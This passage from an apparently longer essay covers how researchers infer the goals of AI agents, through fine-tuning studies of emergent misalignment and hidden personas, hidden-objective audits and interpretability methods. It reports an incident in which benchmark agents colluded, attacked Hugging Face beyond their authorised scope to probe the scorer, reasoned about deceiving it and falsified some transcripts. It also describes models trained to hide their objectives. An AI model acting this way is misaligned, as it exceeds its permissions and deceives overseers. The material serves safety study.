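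Mixing harmful examples with good ones can hide a trait in the same way. When a fifth of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 22.3 per cent when the researchers asked for answers in a format used in programming. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7 per cent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip.

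A model can also connect examples that each look harmless. In a study from late 2025, Betley and others trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as having Wagner as a favourite composer. They mixed these with 3,000 ordinary examples, and only the 90 included an instruction to answer in an unusual format. The trained model normally gave its name as ChatGPT, but when told to use that format, it gave Hitler's name 31 per cent of the time. With the same instruction, 11 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

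A model that had memorised the 90 answers would have done just as well in training. But GPT-4.1 had already been trained on a great deal of text about Hitler, and hardly anyone else fits all 90 facts. By the size principle, these examples strongly favour "speak as Hitler" over "speak as someone who likes Wagner". This does not explain why the model usually gave a different name.

Inoculation changed when the models adopted this persona. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without the instruction, four of the ten models never called themselves Hitler and three did so at most 1 per cent of the time. The models that inoculation had protected did so almost every time when given the instruction, and some did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

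A single trait may be too simple a description of such a model. If a model helps with road trips but turns hostile whenever someone mentions fishing, neither "malicious" nor "helpful" describes it well. The mice that found cheese in some parts of a maze and ignored it in others were similar, but a maze has a limited number of squares, while nobody can list all the wordings that might affect a language model.

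### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

An experimenter can put a new question to a model, but people investigating an incident have to start from what the agents already did. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can break into a program using one specified flaw. To pass, an agent must retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most were copies of an unreleased research model.

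OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the program that scored the test, rather than to steal solutions.

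An AI model labelled the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour, and these labels are part of the evidence. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or passwords and keys | 66 |
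| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program it had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The AI model classified about 60 per cent of the agents as motivated mainly by learning about the scorer, and about 30 per cent as motivated mainly by finding solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues note that these motives are often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want the record of another attempt in order to learn how the scorer had treated that attempt.

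The agents' actions support the conclusion better than these counts do. Within hours of first exchanging messages, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. Agents that only wanted the answers could have stopped there. They carried on because, after reading a paper about the test, they believed the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. A desire to pass and a mistaken belief about the scorer together explain why they spent days on unnecessary work.

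Many of the tasks were also separating cases, though nobody had intended this. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. An agent that wants to solve the task as instructed and one that wants to pass the scorer can behave alike when the task is possible. When it is impossible, the first agent has nothing more to do, but the second has a reason to cheat. The agents that began looking for other routes usually had impossible tasks.

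They had also understood their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A desire to pass does not explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn about the scorer. Many of these agents believed that they had already spoiled their own chances, and one called its sacrifice "rational" for that reason. Others were less willing, including one that prepared a risky experiment, estimated that it might ruin its own result, and removed it minutes before submitting. Agents also shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues found no sign that they tried to benefit from others' work without contributing.

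This could show that a desire to help other agents competed with the desire to pass. It could also be a habit, since one researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators did not set out to examine how the behaviour arose in training.

Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary. They did not have time to check the labels for the 100 agents carefully. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5 per cent of the attackers were copies of that model. They also found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. These problems affect the exact percentages more than the main conclusion, which also rests on what the agents did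 after they had the flags.

### Self-report and written reasoning

Besides a record of their choices, which is all the octopus left, the agents wrote down what they believed, what they wanted and why they changed their minds. Davidson thought an interpreter needs these links between attitudes. For example, the agents' working environments sometimes reset without warning, and some agents guessed that a shortage of memory was the cause. The guess lost support after others reported resets when memory was not short. When one agent accidentally set off an alarm that misled the rest, it wrote that its own test had caused the confusion and that it had to correct the mistake.

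These remarks resemble "I thought it was a cow, but I could only see its head". But a language model has been trained on many explanations of this kind and may produce one because it suits the situation, as Davidson's mouse might learn to say "cheese". The agents then gave better evidence by warning newcomers not to look at the flags, which they thought the scorer would hold against them. Copying a phrase would not by itself lead an agent to take precautions that make sense only if the scorer reads transcripts. However, OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, so earlier training may have encouraged some of this behaviour.

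An agent's stated reasoning may not drive its behaviour, even when it looks sincere. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or questioned whether it was ethical, but Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely limited what they did. In one exception, an agent asked whether it might email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulation. In the transcripts, the concerns that affected behaviour are worded much like those that did not, and only the agents' later actions distinguish them.

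An agent's reasoning about its next step is probably better evidence of its goal than its comments on right and wrong, because an agent that uses its notes to plan will do badly if they have nothing to do with that goal. OpenAI also tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning, which gives them less incentive to make it look good. The agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer and seemed to assume that it would not read their reasoning. They very rarely wrote about hiding from people. They may have had no such aim, or had one without writing it down.

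The 97 matching explanations also prove less than they might seem to, because the agents were nearly all copies of the same model and were reading the same messages. If one influential message said that Hugging Face might hold information about the scorer, many agents could have repeated it as their reason for joining. Their agreement would then be better evidence of what was on the message board than of what each agent wanted.

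Researchers can also ask a model to describe itself. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples that cause emergent misalignment and then on examples that reverse it. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and repaired models rated themselves. The researchers did not show the models any examples of their own behaviour.

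Self-ratings are therefore a useful warning sign, but they may not show that the model knows its own aims. A model that has learned to write like a villain will tend to describe itself as one, just as it gives villainous answers to other questions. A more specific report would be harder to explain this way, such as one in earlier work cited by Tan and colleagues, where models with a hidden trigger agreed that their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message. But a model whose conduct changes with the wording of a question may also describe itself differently depending on the wording, so a tester who asks in plain words may learn only about its ordinary conduct.

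Researchers can check written reasoning by comparing it with activity inside the network, or by changing something it mentions and seeing whether the agent acts differently. In the Hugging Face case, someone could give new copies of the research model an impossible task and a flag, and tell them truthfully that nobody will examine their transcripts. If they submitted the flag and stopped, the explanation in their written reasoning would have passed a serious test. If they attacked Hugging Face anyway, they must have had some other reason. Wijk and colleagues could not try this because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident.

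## Evidence from inside the network

An agent with the wrong goal may pass every test its trainers think of, so many researchers hope to find the goal by looking at the *activations* in its neural network instead. These are the numbers that the network's units compute for each input. An engineer can record all of them, replace any of them, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The psychologists who trained octopuses could remove part of an animal's brain, but they could not read what every cell was doing.

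### Reading activations and changing them

*Probing* means training a second program, usually a much smaller one, to work out some fact from a network's activations. Li and colleagues, for example, trained a language network only on the moves from Othello games. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains, they trained probes to work out what was on the board from the network's activations. The probes succeeded, but similar probes failed on a network with random settings, so the information must have come from training.

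A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it, as *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) points out. For example, a probe might predict the colour of the sky from a game-playing agent's activations even if the colour never affects the agent's moves.

An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change the activations that seem to carry it and check whether the behaviour changes to match. When researchers altered the Othello network's internal record of the board, its predicted moves shifted towards those legal on the altered board. The change has to be selective, because damaging other information could also alter the behaviour.

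Probes and interventions both add to a behavioural test. If an agent runs past a coin, a probe can help show whether it had detected the coin. A researcher can use an intervention to change only the network's record of where the coin is, leaving the level itself unchanged.

### The maze network and its cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which often headed for the top right corner of a maze instead of the cheese. In training, the cheese had always been within a five-by-five area in that corner. When tested on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at a fork, the agent reached the cheese about 71 per cent of the time. Using three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, they correctly predicted whether it would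 reach the cheese in 82 per cent of cases.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or *channels*, each laid out like a rough map of the maze. The researchers found 11 channels whose high values followed the cheese when it was moved. They then ran the network on one maze while replacing the values in these channels with values recorded in another. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, though they seem to carry some other information too.

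Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by raising one of the 32,768 activations at this stage. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This did not work for every location, and worked less well farther from the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

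The researchers describe the channels as representing a goal, but the edits look more like changes to a belief. If someone who wants cheese wrongly believes it is in the kitchen, she will go to the kitchen, but she will still want cheese. When the researchers subtracted the pattern of activations that the cheese produced, the agent often behaved as though it could not see any cheese. An edit that changed the agent's goal would make it pursue something else while it still registered the cheese.

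Adding a pattern associated with the top right-hand corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting the same pattern did not make it less likely to. The experiments therefore explained the agent's pursuit of the cheese, its intended goal, better than its pull towards the corner. It is still unclear whether the network represents the corner as a destination.

### Plans in a box-pushing network

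In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of the game. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, which direction the agent would next enter it from and which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given only the board. The plans decoded from the activations grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the researchers could steer the agent by altering these plans.

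Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. They identified 59 of its 96 channels as storing the paths that the agent and the boxes would take. Erasing what these channels stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, and to 37 random path channels by 41.3 per cent, so the difference was not simply due to the number of channels. Editing the channels for box movements made the agent take a different move in 86 per cent of the cases they tried.

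The researchers also found the connections that extend a path by one square at a time. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. When they made these connections 1.4 times as strong, so that longer paths would remain stable, the network solved a 40-by-40 level. One level is a small test, but someone who knew only the agent's behaviour would have had no reason to try this change.

We can use a plan found inside the network to predict the agent's next moves in detail, but we may not be able to infer the agent's goal from it. In a box-pushing game, the plan for pushing the last box onto its target would be the same whether the agent's goal was to get the box there or to end the level.

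### A language model's map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B a grid written out as text and told it to move to a goal square. A probe that read the model's activations correctly identified the contents of about 70 per cent of the squares. Even on the largest grids, it placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average.

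They used this decoded map to examine the model's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. If the map shows what the model believed, these moves were mistakes about where things were and do not suggest that it had stopped pursuing the goal. We would need this kind of evidence to decide whether the robot that picks up a blue ball has the wrong goal or has mistaken the ball for a red one.

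The decoded map may not show how the model represented the grid. Two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the real grid also accounted for the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did (about 87 against 82.5 per cent). The researchers suggest this was because they had to choose a single square for the goal when the model represented the goal's position only roughly. Allowing several candidate squares improved the match, but also made it easier for any move to count as correct.

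Changing one layer at the points where the probes had read the map did not affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all the layers at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it answered. The model had information about the goal's position, but the researchers could not show that it used this map to choose its moves.

### Searching for a hidden objective

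These researchers knew what to look for, since a maze contains only a few things that an agent might pursue. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue high scores in ways its trainers would not want, and to conceal this objective. They then had four teams investigate the model without being told the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams discovered it. The result shows that people can find an objective nobody has told them about, but with one model and four teams, it is hard to say how much inspecting the network helps in general.

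To compare methods, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each and not to admit to it. For example, some gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58 per cent with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue.

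No tool that read or changed activations did as well. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. They made the investigator slightly worse with models that had received the stronger training.

Internal evidence was most useful when it suggested what to ask. Some models criticised regulation of AI whenever a specific law came up. By chatting alone, the investigator discovered this in one run out of 16. When it also had a list of features that were active in the network, several of which concerned regulation and government, it asked about AI policy and discovered the behaviour in eight. The list suggested a separating case, and the model's answers provided the test. (Two of the tools that only prompted the model did even better, with 15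 out of 16.)

Haiku 4.5 was a small model, and a more capable investigator might use internal evidence better. The hidden behaviours may also have been unusually easy to find inside the network, because narrow training of this kind leaves clear traces. In both exercises, the organisers could check the guesses against what they had trained the models to do, but no such check exists for a goal that a model acquired by accident.

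### Where the labels come from

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in the network that plays the coin game. It is active whenever a coin is on the screen and inactive when she shows the network only monsters and walls, so she labels it "coin". But if coins are the only yellow discs in the game, the feature might respond to any yellow disc. Her evidence is a finite list of cases in which the feature was active or inactive, and many labels fit that list, just as many goals fit the agent's training.

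*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a search through three collections of sentences for those that most strongly activated one unit in a language network. Each collection suggested a different interpretation of the unit.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test of feature labels. A *sparse autoencoder* is a program that breaks a network's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Other researchers had concluded that certain features represent reasoning because they are more active in worked solutions than in ordinary text. Ma and colleagues found such features in several models, then inserted a few words associated with them into text that contained no reasoning. This increased the activity of 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the model and the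 texts.

The researchers then examined 248 of the features that had passed this test, using a language model to guess what each feature responded to and to write counterexamples. Many features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down", and none of the 248 met the researchers' standard for representing reasoning. The phrases had appeared alongside reasoning, much as red patches had appeared alongside people in the monkeys' slides.

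As Ma and colleagues say, a network might still represent reasoning through many features together. Their standard was also strict, since they searched for counterexamples to each feature in up to ten rounds. A new label such as "phrases that introduce an explanation" fits the evidence better than "reasoning", but it too depends on the cases they tried.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

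Even when researchers can try every case, more than one explanation may fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a logical function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are only four combinations of inputs, so we know the network's behaviour completely, but not how it gets its answers. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it might check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

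The researchers searched for every part of the network that could compute XOR with the rest removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in these parts as a step in a logical calculation. A unit can have several interpretations, depending on which activations are counted as 0 and which as 1. The table shows an invented unit whose activation rises with the number of inputs that are 1.

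| Inputs | Activation | Counting 0.5 as 1 | Counting 0.5 as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unit can be read as checking either whether at least one input is 1 or whether both are. Choices like this gave an average of about 536 interpretations for each of the 85 parts, or 45,543 in all.

Méloux and colleagues also chose two ways of calculating XOR and searched the network for groups of units that behaved like the intermediate steps, even when they changed those units' values. Both calculations fitted the network perfectly, in 159 different places altogether. Larger networks generally had more explanations, although training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number.

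Some of the conflicts between these explanations are not worrying, because a network may contain several parts that could each compute XOR. Removing everything else shows that a part can compute XOR, but not that the complete network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including why the parts it leaves out do not matter. This requirement should rule out many explanations, but nobody has shown that it would leave only one.

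Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved more generally that, under reasonable assumptions, a researcher can match any network to any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer could likewise attribute any goal to an agent by choosing its planner freely. Researchers usually limit the matching to *linear* methods, which roughly means adding up activations with fixed weights. But on grids of 11 by 11, Arghal and colleagues' linear probe identified only 39 per cent of the squares, against 76 per cent for a more flexible one. Loosening the limit may therefore reveal information in the network that linear methods miss, but it also allows researchers to find almost anything.

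### What inspection can rule out

Intervening on a network's internals can rule out explanations of what it has learned that its behaviour cannot. Suppose one network sorts animals by their heartbeats and another by scans of their kidneys, and the two always give the same answers. Disabling the units that respond to heartbeats will affect only the first network.

An intervention can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and others, warns that changing activations may activate parts of a network that normally have no effect. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) rejects the word "illusion" because such effects are facts about how networks work. That is true, and it may be enough for someone who only wants to control the network, but explaining why an agent ran past a coin requires knowing which parts of the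 network produced that behaviour.

Combining several methods makes a mistake of this kind less likely. A rival account of the Sokoban channels would have to explain why they predict future pushes, why erasing them ruins the agent's play, why editing them changes its moves, and why the connections between them extend paths by one square. A very different account that explained all four findings would be hard to find.

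Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to predict behaviour in new cases. "Coin" and "yellow disc" give different predictions for a silver coin, so researchers can record both predictions and then show the network a silver coin. This test can't separate the rival explanations of the XOR network, because they agree on all four combinations of inputs. Most agents, however, will meet situations that nobody has tried, and rival explanations of their behaviour will often disagree about some of them.

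All of this evidence helps an observer to know what an agent has learned, but it does less to explain why a state is about one thing rather than another. Suppose an engineer examines the earlier network, which got one sum wrong in a hundred million. The engineer finds that it adds in columns, and that for this sum the activation that should have carried a 1 into the tens column was slightly too low. This supports the view that the network adds and made a carrying mistake, since one mechanism accounts for all its answers, including the wrong one.

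But the unit did exactly what its settings determined. Saying that it failed to carry assumes that carrying was its job. Someone who thinks the network correctly computes an odd function can accept every measurement and say that this unit produces the odd value. Kripke's sceptic would likewise accept facts about a speaker's wiring and still deny that they settle what the speaker means.

A functional theory of content could supply the missing standard if, for example, training preserved the unit because it carried digits correctly in other sums. Inspecting the network can then provide facts needed to apply the theory, such as which of an agent's internal states contributed to its success. Inspection would not show which theory is correct when theories differ on whether such a state represents the coin or the wall.

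Davidson would also ask whether the agent can be wrong by its own standard. The Sokoban network does something that looks a little like self-correction. When a path in its plan runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along the path and remove its last few steps, so that another path can replace it. This happens before the agent moves and without a trainer pointing out the problem. Davidson could reply that the network merely replaces one plan with another, like the program that corrects a ship's position. To answer him, researchers would need to find a state that registers the earlier plan as mistaken and show that the agent plans differently because of it.
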